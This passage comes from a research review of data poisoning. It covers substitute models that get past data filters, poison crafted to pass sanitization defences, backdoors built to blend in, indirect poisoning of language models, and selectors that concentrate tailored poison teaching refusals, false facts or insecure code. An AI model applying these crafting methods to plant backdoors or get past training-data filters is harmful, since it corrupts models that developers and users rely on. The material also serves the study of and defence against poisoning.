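By the time an attacker gets an answer, the developer may also have replaced the filter. In Lowd and Meek's experiments, adding well-chosen words to spam reduced the amount the filters blocked by 63% to nearly 100%. Once retrained on some of the altered messages, the filters blocked about as much as before. That test favours the defender, because the filters were retrained on labelled examples of the attack, which a developer who has not noticed any poison would not have.

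A public selection mask is also one-off feedback, but it gives the attacker more information. It may cover millions of pages written by other people, and some of them will lie near the cutoff even though the attacker did not place them there. Lowd and Meek asked what an attacker could learn from passive observation alone, but left the question open.

### Borrowing a model that agrees

An attacker who gets no answers from the filter can still guess what it has learned. Lowd and Meek compared word frequencies in public collections of ordinary English and a public archive of spam, and picked words that were much more common in the ordinary text. A naive Bayes filter computes its weights in a very similar way, so the list was a crude proxy for such a filter.

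The researchers estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. Without any queries, an attacker using the best word lists would need 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against a maximum entropy filter, another statistical filter that gives each word a weight. After more than 60,000 queries, the figures fell to 29 and 9. Reuters news articles gave the best no-query list against naive Bayes but the worst against the maximum entropy filter, at 735 words, so an attacker without feedback could not have known which text collection to use.

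A proxy can be a different type of model from its target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) studied substitute models, which an attacker trains on a target's answers and then uses to craft inputs that the target will misclassify. It reports that neural networks and logistic regression could each stand in for every type of classifier tested except decision trees. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of separate tests, much as a web-data pipeline applies separate limits on length and symbols. A smooth model may therefore be a poor proxy for those limits, although developers often publish them.

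Substitutes can work even when they are noticeably inaccurate. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), attacks built on substitutes trained with 800 queries succeeded 96% of the time against a model hosted by Amazon and 89% of the time against one hosted by Google. In tests, such substitutes gave the same label as their targets on only about 72% to 89% of inputs.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain how an imperfect substitute can be good enough. Suppose the attacker changes an input by a small distance ε, in the direction that raises the proxy's score fastest. In simplified form, the real filter's score then rises by about

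ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ,

where ‖g‖ measures how sharply the filter's score responds to changes in the input, and θ is the angle between the directions that the two models favour. If the directions match, cos θ is 1 and the attacker gets the full gain. At 60 degrees the gain is half as large, and at 90 degrees there is none. The two models can disagree about many individual inputs and still point in similar directions.

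The stability of the proxy matters too. A complicated proxy may have many small peaks that the real filter lacks, and the attacker's search can get stuck on one of them. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler models typically make better substitutes. Attackers also do better by pushing an input well past the proxy's decision boundary than just beyond it, because the input can then still pass the real filter if the two models disagree somewhat. With poisoned text, however, raising a record's score tends to weaken its payload.

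Their experiments covered handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. Their poisoning experiments tested whether poison designed using one model lowers the accuracy of another model that trains on it. Getting past a data filter is closer to their evasion experiments, in which the attacker changes an input to get a different decision.

For text, the closest evidence comes from search engines. *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) describes an earlier attack, PRADA, in which the attacker trained a substitute ranking model and used it to choose word replacements that would raise a passage in the real rankings. Tamber and Lin tried the same manipulations on eleven models that score a passage's relevance to a query, without using the models' weights.

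When one unrelated sentence was inserted at the start of a relevant passage, the altered passage ranked in the top five between 33% and 74% of the time across nine retrieval and reranking models. GPT-4o gave such passages a perfect relevance score 53% of the time, and a small Llama 3.1 model did so 23% of the time. Other manipulations transferred badly. When the query was repeated in a random passage, one reranker ranked that passage first 29% of the time, but GPT-4o never gave it a high score.

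These results show that the same method can work on many scorers, which is a weaker finding than showing that the same text can work on many scorers. In the sentence experiment, the researchers started from passages that each model already ranked highly. A relevance model also compares the passage with a query, while a quality filter scores the text alone.

### Accuracy where it counts

Suppose a filter judges 1,000 texts, of which 800 are clearly good or clearly bad and 200 lie near the cutoff. Proxy A gets all the clear cases right and guesses at random on the rest, so it agrees with the filter on about 900 texts. Proxy B gets four out of five right in both groups, so it agrees on 800. If the attacker's drafts all lie near the cutoff, A is right about half the time and B is right 80% of the time.

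When Tramèr and colleagues copied linear models with several classes from labels alone, the copies agreed with the originals more often on ordinary test data than on random points, which suggested that ordinary examples lie far from the decision boundary. The opposite happened with one copy of a decision tree for detecting spam, which matched the original on every random input they tried but on only 87% of real test emails. An attacker therefore learns little from an accuracy figure unless it was measured on texts like the ones they plan to submit.

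Overall accuracy is even less informative when the selector keeps only a small share of the pool. The next table illustrates this with figures calculated from assumptions, not measured on a real filter. It assumes that the filter's scores and the proxy's scores both follow a bell curve, that the selector keeps the top 15% of the pool, and that the attacker's drafts score like the rest of the pool before any selection. The attacker writes 16 drafts and submits the one the proxy scores highest. "Agreement" is the share of the whole pool on which the filter and the proxy would make the same decision if each kept its own top 15%.

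| Correlation between proxy and filter | Agreement on the pool | Chance that the chosen draft passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 80% |
| 1 | 100% | 93% |

A worthless proxy agrees with the filter on 75% of the pool because both reject most of it. A rule that rejected everything would agree on 85%, more than the proxy with a correlation of 0.5, but it would not help an attacker choose a draft.

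The best of 16 drafts scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy. Its average score on the real filter is 1.77 times the correlation between the two, which gives 0.88 for a correlation of 0.5 and 1.59 for 0.9. The pass rates depend on how these averages compare with the cutoff of 1.04 and how much individual drafts vary around them. Because of that variation, some drafts pass at a correlation of 0.5 and some fail at 0.9.

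The proxy can also be less accurate if the attacker makes more drafts. With 1,000 drafts instead of 16, a proxy with a correlation of only 0.5 would pick a passing draft about 75% of the time. Searches on that scale are realistic for a proxy that runs on the attacker's own computer. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, allowed up to 256 candidate edits at each of 512 steps, more than 130,000 in all, and found that smaller searches can make text scorers look more robust than they are. They searched against the target model itself, so their results do not show how much of the gain from a larger search against a proxy would carry over to the filter.

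The 75% is probably optimistic for a real proxy. A long search favours texts that the proxy overrates, and the calculation assumes that the correlation stays the same at the extremes. Tamber and colleagues describe a similar problem in chatbot training, where a model learns to earn high scores from a reward model and may find low-quality answers that score well.

### What a perfect copy leaves unknown

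Even if the attacker has a perfect copy of the scoring rule and submits the best of 16 drafts, that draft fails 7% of the time in the illustration, because none of the drafts reaches the cutoff. That figure assumes the attacker's drafts score as well as the rest of the pool. If the developer adds a large collection of well-edited text and the pool's scores rise by one standard deviation, the pass rate drops from 93% to 29%. It drops by the same amount if the pool stays the same but adding the payload lowers each draft's score by one standard deviation.

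An attacker who has both the scorer and a released dataset can estimate the cutoff for that release by scoring every text in the dataset and finding the lowest score. The next release may have a different cutoff because its budget and candidate pool may differ. With a top-k selector, the attacker's own submissions also move the cutoff, so similar drafts submitted in a large batch can displace one another.

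Other stages may reject a text that the copied filter would accept. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 5.5% of the pages with planted comments survived every stage. With a perfect proxy for the quality classifier, the attacker might have passed every page that reached it, but all else equal, this would have raised the survival rate only to 11.6%, because the general rules and language checks had already removed the other pages.

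## How can one example satisfy both the filter and the attacker?

An attacker with a good proxy can find text that the filter will keep, but most such text is harmless. The attacker needs examples that also change the model trained on them. This is a constrained optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the most effective examples among those that pass the filter.

### A problem with two levels

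If D is the clean data and P is the poison, the attacker's problem is to

choose P to maximise H(θ*),

subject to s(x) ≥ c for every x in P, with at most m examples in P,

where θ* is the model with the lowest training loss on D and P together.

H measures the harm the trained model does, s is the filter's score and c is the cutoff. Training loss measures how badly a model fits its data. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses the same structure for filters that remove suspicious examples, except that more suspicious examples get higher scores.

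The attacker chooses P, but the harm depends on θ*, which the developer's training run produces through a second optimisation. To compare two batches of poison exactly, the attacker would have to train a model on each. Koh and colleagues note that such two-level problems are generally intractable, so attackers look for approximations. A top-k selector makes the problem harder, because the poison itself can change the cutoff.

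The measure of harm depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to ruin a spam filter would measure its error rate on ordinary email. For a backdoor, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the intended behaviour. Fendley and colleagues list this alongside clean performance, which the attacker must also preserve because a backdoored model that does badly on ordinary inputs would arouse suspicion.

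The two aims conflict because an example that looks like the rest of the data usually teaches the model little it would not have learned anyway. The examples that would change the model most tend to be unusual, so a filter that looks for outliers removes them. With selectors that reward usefulness, the conflict is between a record's score and its payload, as Ren and colleagues found.

### A case worked by hand

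For example, a simple model might predict how long a loaf takes to bake by averaging the times in its training recipes. The clean recipes average 40 minutes. A filter removes any recipe more than 20 minutes from that average. An attacker who wants people to burn their bread controls 3 of every 100 recipes.

Without a filter, the attacker could submit recipes that call for 2,000 minutes and raise the average to 98.8. The filter would remove those recipes. The best the attacker can do is to submit recipes of exactly 60 minutes, which gives

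0.97 × 40 + 0.03 × 60 = 40.6.

If r is the largest distance the filter allows, a 3% share of poison at that distance shifts the average by 0.03r, here 0.6 minutes. The filter makes the attack almost harmless, but an attacker who knows r can still cause this full shift. One who guesses that r is 10 will cause half of it, and one who guesses 25 will cause none, because the filter will remove every poisoned recipe.

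The limit exists only because the filter checks the quantity the attacker wants to change. If it scored writing quality instead, as many filters for language-model data do, a well-written recipe with a baking time of 2,000 minutes would pass, and the average would again rise to 98.8.

### How much damage a filter allows

For a model with thousands of parameters, nobody can find the worst possible poison by inspection. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated an upper limit on the damage without testing every attack. They studied linear classifiers with two classes, protected by two filters. The sphere filter removes examples too far from the centre of their class. The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two class centres, the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart.

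To find a ceiling, take any fixed model θ and calculate

U(θ) = average loss on the clean data + ε × loss on the worst example the filter would keep,

where ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. Whatever poison the attacker chooses, it cannot raise the loss of this fixed model above U(θ). Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total cannot be above U(θ) either. And because losses are never negative, its loss on the clean data alone must also be below that ceiling.

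Every choice of θ gives a valid ceiling on the damage, and the researchers search for the lowest one. They find the worst permitted example for the current model, adjust the model to fit it better, and repeat. The examples they collect form an attack, which shows how much damage is achievable. If that damage is close to the ceiling, no other attack could do much more.

The guarantee is approximate. It assumes that a model's loss on its training data is close to its loss on new data, and that the filter does not remove clean examples that matter. It also requires a convex loss, so that training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the method gives no guarantee for language models.

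Steinhardt and colleagues first tested filters that used the true class centres, then more realistic ones that calculated the centres from the poisoned data. The table shows the error rates after they added 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones.

| Dataset | Error without poison | Error when the filter knows the true centres | Error when poison affects the centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
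| Dogfish (photos of dogs and fish) | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |

The 4% is the worst result from any attack they tried. The certified ceilings were 7% for the digits and 10% for the photos.

Poison can weaken a filter that learns from the same data. In the baking example, if the filter calculates its centre from all the recipes, the poison pulls the centre towards itself and can then sit farther out and still pass. At a 3% share, this raises the greatest possible shift only from 0.60 to 0.62 minutes. At 30%, the shift rises from 6 minutes to 8.6, assuming that all the clean recipes still pass. The slab filter is more vulnerable because moving a centre also rotates the line along which the filter measures distance. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets as resilient with up to 5% poison.

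Text was much easier to attack. On IMDB, a collection of reviews labelled positive or negative, 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true centres. The model counted 89,527 different words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review was positive. These irrelevant words gave the attacker more ways to alter an example without moving it outside the permitted region.

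### Outliers that vouch for one another

Koh and colleagues tested the sphere and slab filters along with three others, which remove examples far from their nearest neighbours, examples that do not fit the main patterns in the data, and examples with high training loss. Each filter discarded 5% of each class. The attacker did not know which filter the defender would use, so the poison had to pass all five. None of the earlier attacks they tested could do this.

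An attacker can defeat the nearest-neighbour filter by putting several odd examples close together. Each one then has near neighbours, even if the whole group is far from the clean data. Koh and colleagues proved that for two common linear classifiers, clustering does not weaken the attack in principle. If the filter permits a convex region for each class, two distinct poisoned examples, repeated as often as necessary, can have the same effect as any larger variety.

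Repeated examples would be easy to find, so the researchers suggest adding a little random noise to each copy. That might not work on web data, where pipelines such as Olmo 3's also remove near-duplicates.

The high-loss filter is harder to plan for because the poison influences which examples it discards. The filter trains a model on all the data, including the poison, and discards the examples that the model fits badly. Koh and colleagues get around this by first choosing a bad model that they want the defender to learn, which they call a decoy, and then looking for poison that would make training produce it.

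The baking example shows how this avoids repeated training. Suppose the attacker wants an average of 40.6 minutes. Training settles where the pulls of all the recipes cancel out. The 97 clean recipes each pull the average down by 0.6, a total of 58.2, so the three poisoned recipes must each pull it up by 19.4, which requires a baking time of 60 minutes. A target of 42 minutes would require poisoned recipes of about 107 minutes, which the filter would remove, so the attacker can tell immediately that this target is unachievable.

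A decoy-based attack took 27 seconds to reach 17% error on Enron, a collection of spam and legitimate email, while a method that traced the effect of each small change through training took 286 minutes. The decoy also helps the attacker get past the high-loss filter, because the attacker can choose examples that the bad model will fit well. The attack raised the Enron error rate to 24% when it accounted for this filter, but to only 10% when it did not.

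The next table shows the highest error rate that each of the study's three attacks caused against the filter that limited it most. The attacker always added 3 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones.

| Dataset | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam or legitimate email) | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB (positive or negative reviews) | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | 1% | little change |

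Dogfish did worse here than in the earlier test, where ten times as much poison caused at most 4% error. The earlier defence was stronger because it applied the sphere and slab filters together and used the true centres, while Koh and colleagues tested one filter at a time and calculated the centres from poisoned data.

These results show that a filter can fail badly against poison designed to pass it, but the attacker had advantages that few real attackers would have. Koh and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. Their poisoned emails and reviews were also lists of word counts, which did not have to form sentences, so a filter that checks fluency would probably reject many of them.

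### Backdoors that blend in

A limit on a model's overall error does not rule out a backdoor, because a backdoor may affect only a handful of inputs. Training on poisoned data tends to make an image classifier represent poisoned and clean images differently, so the two form separate clusters inside the model. Many backdoor detectors rely on this separation. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed attacks that reduce it in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*.

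In an ordinary backdoor attack, every training image with the trigger has the attacker's chosen label, so the model can learn to predict that label from the trigger alone. Qi and colleagues gave some of the images with the trigger their correct labels. The model then had to use the rest of the image too, and its internal representations of poisoned images moved closer to those of clean ones. This also weakened the backdoor, so the researchers used faint and varied versions of the trigger in training, then a full-strength version to activate the backdoor.

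They tested the attacks on CIFAR-10, using 150 images with the attacker's label. SPECTRE, the strongest of the four detectors they tried, removed at least 96% of the poison from each of six ordinary attacks. It removed 6.9% of the poison from one of the new attacks and none from the other. After they retrained the model on the remaining data, the ordinary attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time, while the new ones succeeded 69% and 95% of the time.

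The new poison was harder to separate from clean data, but the two did not overlap completely. The researchers showed this by using their knowledge of which images were poisoned to draw the best possible boundary between them. A detector that used a different criterion might therefore still find the poison.

The experiments on linear and image classifiers changed how researchers approached defence, although developers now train far larger models on far more data. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) describes filters that assume poison lies far from clean data as easy to break. It also lists defences that change the training instead, for instance by heavily altering the training examples or combining the predictions of several models. These methods try to limit the effect of poison that is already in the training data.

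### Poison that never shows the behaviour

In the attacks on the baking assistant described earlier, each poisoned record contains both the trigger and the payload, so a developer who suspected a duck rhyme could search the data for it. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Winter Soldier* that a language model can learn a response that appears nowhere in its training data. They call this indirect data poisoning.

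Their purpose was harmless, to let dataset owners find out whether someone had trained a model on their data. The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and adds crafted texts to the dataset. If a model later favours the secret response when given the secret prompt, it was probably trained on that dataset.

Like the TRAK selector, the method compares gradients. Suppose that learning the secret would raise one parameter by 3 units and lower another by 4. A different text that raises the first by 6 and lowers the second by 8 pushes the model in exactly the same direction. The researchers therefore look for a poisoned text x that maximises

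cos(g(secret), g(x)),

where g is the gradient. Real models have millions of parameters or more, so the match is only partial. The full secret never appears in the data, although a sample of the poison in the paper does contain a few fragments of the secret prompt.

Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and the models did about as well on standard benchmarks as clean ones. To test for the secret, the researchers checked whether its tokens were among the model's most likely predictions. A random token has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of being in a clean model's top 20. For the largest model, the probability of a result this strong arising by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

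That tiny probability means the owner can detect the poison's effect with great confidence. The effect may still be too weak to be dangerous, since a token can be among a model's top 20 predictions and rarely appear in its answers. The indirect method hid the behaviour but worked less well than putting the secret directly into the training data.

The poison also failed to satisfy the filter. It read like scrambled fragments of articles, and a standard quality classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues had not tried to make it look natural. They could have required the text to pass the classifier, but this would have left fewer texts to choose from and might have made the gradients match less closely. They suggest that future work could make the poison harder to spot, and acknowledge that others could use the method to teach harmful behaviour.

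*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites Winter Soldier and experiments with "declaration-based" and "demonstration-based" poison. Judging by the names, the first consists of texts that state a behaviour and the second of texts that give examples of it.

### When crafting fails

Disguising poisoned examples can weaken their effect until the attack fails. Qi and colleagues measured this by keeping 150 images that contained the trigger and had the attacker's label, while varying the number of correctly labelled images that contained the trigger.

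| Correctly labelled images with the trigger | Attack success without a detector | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

With about 200 correctly labelled images, SPECTRE no longer removes any poison, so adding more of these images only weakens the backdoor. The figures are averages of three runs and vary by several points, which is probably why the attack seems to do slightly better after filtering in the row for 200.

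The attacker cannot simply make up for a weak payload with more examples. When Qi and colleagues increased the number of images with the attacker's label to 1,000, the trigger became a more obvious pattern and the detectors caught much more of the poison. Using less poison was also not enough by itself, since SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poison from an ordinary attack with only 50 images.

Crafting can also fail because no example that passes the filter would do much harm. This protected the handwritten digits, where 1s and 7s are so distinct that the sphere and slab filters left little room between the two classes. Adding a filter can shrink the permitted region, but some filters make no difference. Koh and colleagues found that removing the sphere filter would let an attacker change the model almost without limit, while removing the nearest-neighbour filter would not help the attacker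 at all. Another filter therefore adds little protection if it rejects only examples that are harmless or that existing filters already reject.

The third way to fail is to work from a wrong proxy, because the attacker has to predict both the filter and the trained model and can be wrong about either. Koh and colleagues tested this by changing the defender's regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. When the defender used a tenth of the regularisation the attacker had expected, the error that one attack caused on Enron fell below 10% against the sphere filter. Another attack still caused 22% error.

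They also changed the defender's training algorithm and, in a separate test, the loss function. The attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the high-loss filter greatly reduced the damage. That filter uses a trained model to decide what to remove, so an attacker who is wrong about the model will also be wrong about which examples the filter removes.

An attacker's mistaken assumptions about the victim's training matter for backdoors as well. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, used trial training runs to find which images would make the most effective poison. On CIFAR-10, this raised the attack's success rate from 87.1% to 92.3% with the same amount of poison. They cite research that found that an earlier version of the method had limitations when the trial runs used different settings from the victim's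 training.

Indirect poison can still work when the attacker's model differs in some ways from the developer's. Bouaziz and colleagues found that poison crafted on one size of model also worked on others, and that larger models produced more effective poison for the smallest one. Demontis and colleagues, by contrast, had usually got better results from simpler substitute models. But all the models in *Winter Soldier* used the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and the researchers warn that the poison might not transfer to a model with a different tokenizer.

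An attacker who is unsure of the filter can leave a safety margin. If the limit in the baking example might be either 15 or 20 minutes from the average, recipes of 55 minutes will pass in both cases. They raise the average by 0.45 minutes, three-quarters of the increase possible for an attacker who knew the limit was 20 minutes.

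## Do instruction-data selectors remove poison or concentrate it?

A selector that prefers helpful, well-written records can remove much of the poison if the attacker hasn't written it to score well. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) poisoned 1% of the training data with records that taught a model to praise or disparage a chosen topic, such as abortion, or to insert a fixed piece of code into its programs. They had ChatGPT rate every record, as the AlpaGasus selector does, and discarded those with low ratings. In four of their seven tests, a model trained on the remaining data behaved much like one trained on clean data. The poisoned answers fitted their questions badly, which lowered their ratings.

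Ren and colleagues tested a more careful attacker, an outside supplier with a copy of the selector. For each request, the supplier writes several answers that carry the payload, scores them and submits only the best one. Ren and colleagues call this utility-hijacking, because the poison is selected for appearing useful. When the attack works, the selected data contains a larger share of poison than the pool did.

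### Measuring concentration

The enrichment factor, E, is the poison's share of the selected data divided by its share of the pool. Suppose a pool of 10,000 records contains 1,000 poisoned ones, and the selector keeps 1,500 records, 600 of them poisoned. The poison's share rises from 10% to 40%, so E is 4.

The same figure follows from the survival rates. Let r be the poison's share of the pool, and let S_p and S_c be the survival rates of poisoned and clean records. In a pool of N records, the selector keeps r × N × S_p poisoned records and (1 − r) × N × S_c clean ones. The poison's share of the selected data is therefore

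r S_p / (r S_p + (1 − r) S_c),

and dividing by r gives

E = S_p / (r S_p + (1 − r) S_c).

In the example, S_p is 0.6 and S_c is 0.1 (900 of 9,000 clean records), so E = 0.6 / (0.06 + 0.09) = 4.

The denominator, 0.15, is the fraction of the whole pool that the selector keeps, which is the budget b. The formula therefore shrinks to

E = S_p / b.

Multiplying a reported enrichment factor, E, by the selection budget gives the poison's survival rate. At a 15% budget, an E of 1 means that the selector kept 15% of the poison, the same as its rate for all records. An E of 6.07 means that it kept about 91%, and the maximum of 1 / 0.15, or about 6.67, means that it kept every poisoned record. If the pool holds more poisoned records than the selector can keep, the maximum is instead 1/r, where r is the poisoned fraction of the pool.

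A smaller selection budget raises the maximum share of poison in the selected data. If all 1,000 poisoned records in the example survive, they make up two-thirds of the selected data at a 15% budget and a quarter at 40%. Ren and colleagues measured three combinations of selector and payload that were open to attack, and in all three, enrichment fell steadily as the budget grew from 10% to 40%. A developer who selects more strictly to get better data may therefore end up with a higher concentration of tailored poison.

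### How much tailoring adds

In the main experiments, Ren and colleagues added poisoned examples to Alpaca-GPT4, a public set of requests with answers from GPT-4, so that 9 to 10% of the pool was poisoned. The selectors then kept the top 15% of the pool.

For the refusal payload, which teaches a model to turn down harmless requests, the baseline was poison modelled on an earlier attack that takes no account of the selector. LESS, which estimates each record's influence on training, gave this baseline an enrichment factor of 1.85 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1.93 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Tailoring the poison to the selector raised these factors to 5.18 and 5.67. LESS kept 28 to 29% of the baseline poison and 78 to 85% of the tailored poison. In another comparison, tailoring raised the enrichment factor from 1.21 to 6.07 and the share of poison kept from 18% to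 91%.

All three baselines were above 1, so these selectors mildly favoured even poison that nobody had adapted to them. To check that the selector caused the additional enrichment of tailored poison, Ren and colleagues picked the same number of records at random from a pool containing that poison. Enrichment fell to 1.11, close to the 1 expected by chance.

The baseline also represents a supplier who gets no feedback. Ren and colleagues report no figures for a supplier who sees only coarse grades. Enrichment in that case would probably fall between the other two, because even coarse grades let a supplier discard the worst drafts.

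### What the trained models did

Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 94% when the training data was selected with IFD, which favours difficult records. They rose only to 19% with LESS, even though it kept about 80% of the poison. The concentration of poison in the selected data therefore does not determine the harm on its own.

For the insecure-code payload, the researchers looked for three known types of security flaw in programs written by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. DEITA kept all 93 poisoned records in a pool of 1,488, raising their share from 6% of the pool to 42% of the selected data. Over three training runs, the poisoned models wrote insecure code in 56, 56 and 41 of 90 tests, while models trained on clean data never did. The selection figures and test results do not match exactly, because the researchers trained the models before narrowing the pool to these three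 flaws.

The false facts had a smaller effect. Ren and colleagues measured it with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. On the same large model, poison selected by IFD lowered the share of correct multiple-choice answers by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 7.9). Training on the whole pool without selection lowered it by 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

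The set IFD selected had fewer poisoned records than the whole pool (200 of 825, compared with 500 of 5,500) but a higher share of poison (24%, compared with 9%). This suggests that concentration mattered more than the raw count. In a further test, the researchers kept the 625 clean records IFD had selected and replaced its 200 poisoned records with 200 picked at random from the 500. The model scored 30.7% with either set of poison, compared with 36.2% for clean training. IFD had not selected unusually potent poison, so any harm it added came from raising the poison's share. This test used a single training run, and Ren and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

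On the smaller Qwen model, DEITA's selection lowered the TruthfulQA score by 7.2 points, while AlpaGasus's lowered it by 0.3. Across the six selectors, higher enrichment tended to go with a larger loss of truthfulness, but six selectors are too few to establish a firm relationship.

General ability hardly changed. In the false-fact experiments, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most about one point. In the code experiments, scores on HumanEval, a test of whether generated programs work, fell by an average of 0.4 points. A developer who checked only these benchmarks would not notice a problem.

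### Larger scoring models and smaller proxies

IFD uses a language model to calculate its scores, and Ren and colleagues found that it selected more poison when that model was larger. They kept the pool fixed, lowered the budget to 5% and changed only the size of the scoring model. Enrichment rose from 2.84 with 8 billion parameters to 5.12 with 14 billion and 7.04 with 32 billion. The selector kept 14%, 26% and 35% of the poison, respectively. It could not have kept much more than half, because the pool held about twice as many poisoned records as the selector could keep.

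The falsehood of the poisoned answers cannot explain this trend alone, and their style probably contributed. A larger model may have learned more facts and so assign false answers lower probability, which would raise their difficulty scores. But when the researchers used true and false answers written in matching styles, the effect reversed.

The supplier did not need the victim's 32-billion-parameter model to rank the poison. When the supplier ranked it with an 8-billion-parameter proxy instead, the poison reached an enrichment factor of 7.07. This is a fairly easy test of a proxy, because both models belong to the Qwen3 family and the supplier knew that the victim used IFD.

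Reducing the poison in the pool from 10% to 0.5% left the victim with much less poison, even though enrichment rose from 7.04 to 12.81. The poison's share of the selected data equals its share of the pool multiplied by enrichment, so it fell from about 70% to 6.4%. The survival rate of poisoned records rose from 35% to 64%, largely because they no longer competed with one another for places. With 1% poison in the pool, enrichment was 10.78, so about 11% of the selected data was poisoned.

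Ren and colleagues trained no models in these tests of scale, transfer and low poison rates, so the effect on behaviour is unknown. But even a small share of poison can change a model's behaviour. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones, without a selector. The poisoned examples taught the models to include a chosen year, animal, place or name in their poems. The models did so 38.8% of the time, averaged over all the variations.

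### Why each selector has a blind spot

The next table gives the enrichment Ren and colleagues measured at a 15% budget, with survival rates calculated from it. The LESS row is the average for the smaller Qwen model.

| Payload | Selector | Enrichment | Poison kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | LESS | 5.18 | 78% |
| False facts | IFD | 3.63 | 54% |
| False facts | DEITA | 3.59 | 54% |
| False facts | AlpaGasus | 0.17 | 3% |
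| False facts | LESS | 0.09 | 1% |
| Insecure code | DEITA | 6.67 | 100% |
| Insecure code | IFD | 0 | 0% |

IFD also concentrated the refusals, while DEITA diluted them. A developer who switched from IFD to DEITA after a refusal attack would have a selector that admitted every piece of insecure code. One who switched from DEITA to LESS because of false facts would be vulnerable to refusal attacks. Ren and colleagues did not show that any selector is safe against all three payloads, and they make no claims about combinations they did not measure.

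The way IFD scores examples could explain why it let in the refusals and kept out the insecure code. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) explains that IFD measures how much the request affects the difficulty of generating the answer. A request for a bread recipe gives a model little reason to expect a refusal, so the refusal counts as difficult. Most of the insecure code is the program the user asked for, so the request makes it easy to predict.

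DEITA uses one model to score how complex an instruction is and another to score how good the record is. A flat refusal is likely to get a low quality score, but a long program with one unsafe step can score high on both.

LESS starts from examples of the task the developer wants the model to learn. According to *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026), it compares their gradients with the changes each candidate would make to the model during training, and favours candidates that push in a similar direction. Whether it selects a poisoned record therefore depends on the examples the developer chose. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) says LESS does not account for "safety", meaning that it can pick records, such as medical misconceptions that happen to suit a medical task, that damage the model's general abilities.

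AlpaGasus uses a language model to rate each record, so it may detect wrong answers. It did well against these false facts, but this method can miss other kinds of poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested an LLM judge on 100 poisoned records mixed with 5,040 clean ones. The judge rated each record for safety, privacy and relevance. The judge and several anomaly detectors all performed poorly, and the best of them missed most of the poison.

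These differences make combining selectors attractive. Ren and colleagues propose a defence, CONCERT, which keeps only records that two dissimilar selectors both rank highly.

### What happens near the cutoff

A selector can distinguish poison from clean data well on average and still admit a lot of poison, because only the top-ranked records enter training. Suppose a selector gives 60% of the poison the lowest scores in the pool and the other 40% the highest. The poison's average score might be lower than the clean data's, but if the selector keeps 15% of the pool, it will admit 40% of the poison, an enrichment factor of 0.4 / 0.15, or 2.67.

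Ren and colleagues built a diagnostic called CREST to test this. The developer scores a batch of known poison with the selector and counts how much of it scores above the cutoff. Because the method requires labelled examples of the payload, developers can use it to compare selectors in advance but not to find unknown poison in a live pool.

It also shows how poison shifts the cutoff. With DEITA, 59.6% of the false-fact poison scored above the cutoff for the clean records alone. Adding the poison to the pool raised the cutoff, and only about 54% of the poison passed.

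AlpaGasus selected about 13 of the 500 poisoned records, although none scored above the clean cutoff. A 15% budget allows 750 records from a pool of 5,000 clean ones. Adding the 500 poisoned records raises that number to 825, so the selector has to go further down its ranking, and some of the extra records it selects are poisoned. A developer could avoid this by fixing the number of records to select instead of the percentage.

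### Selection without a tailored attack

Ren's main experiments used poison designed to pass data selection. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, also tested ordinary harmful data and data that looks harmless. Their poison was intended to weaken the trained model's safety in general, making it more willing to help with dangerous requests.

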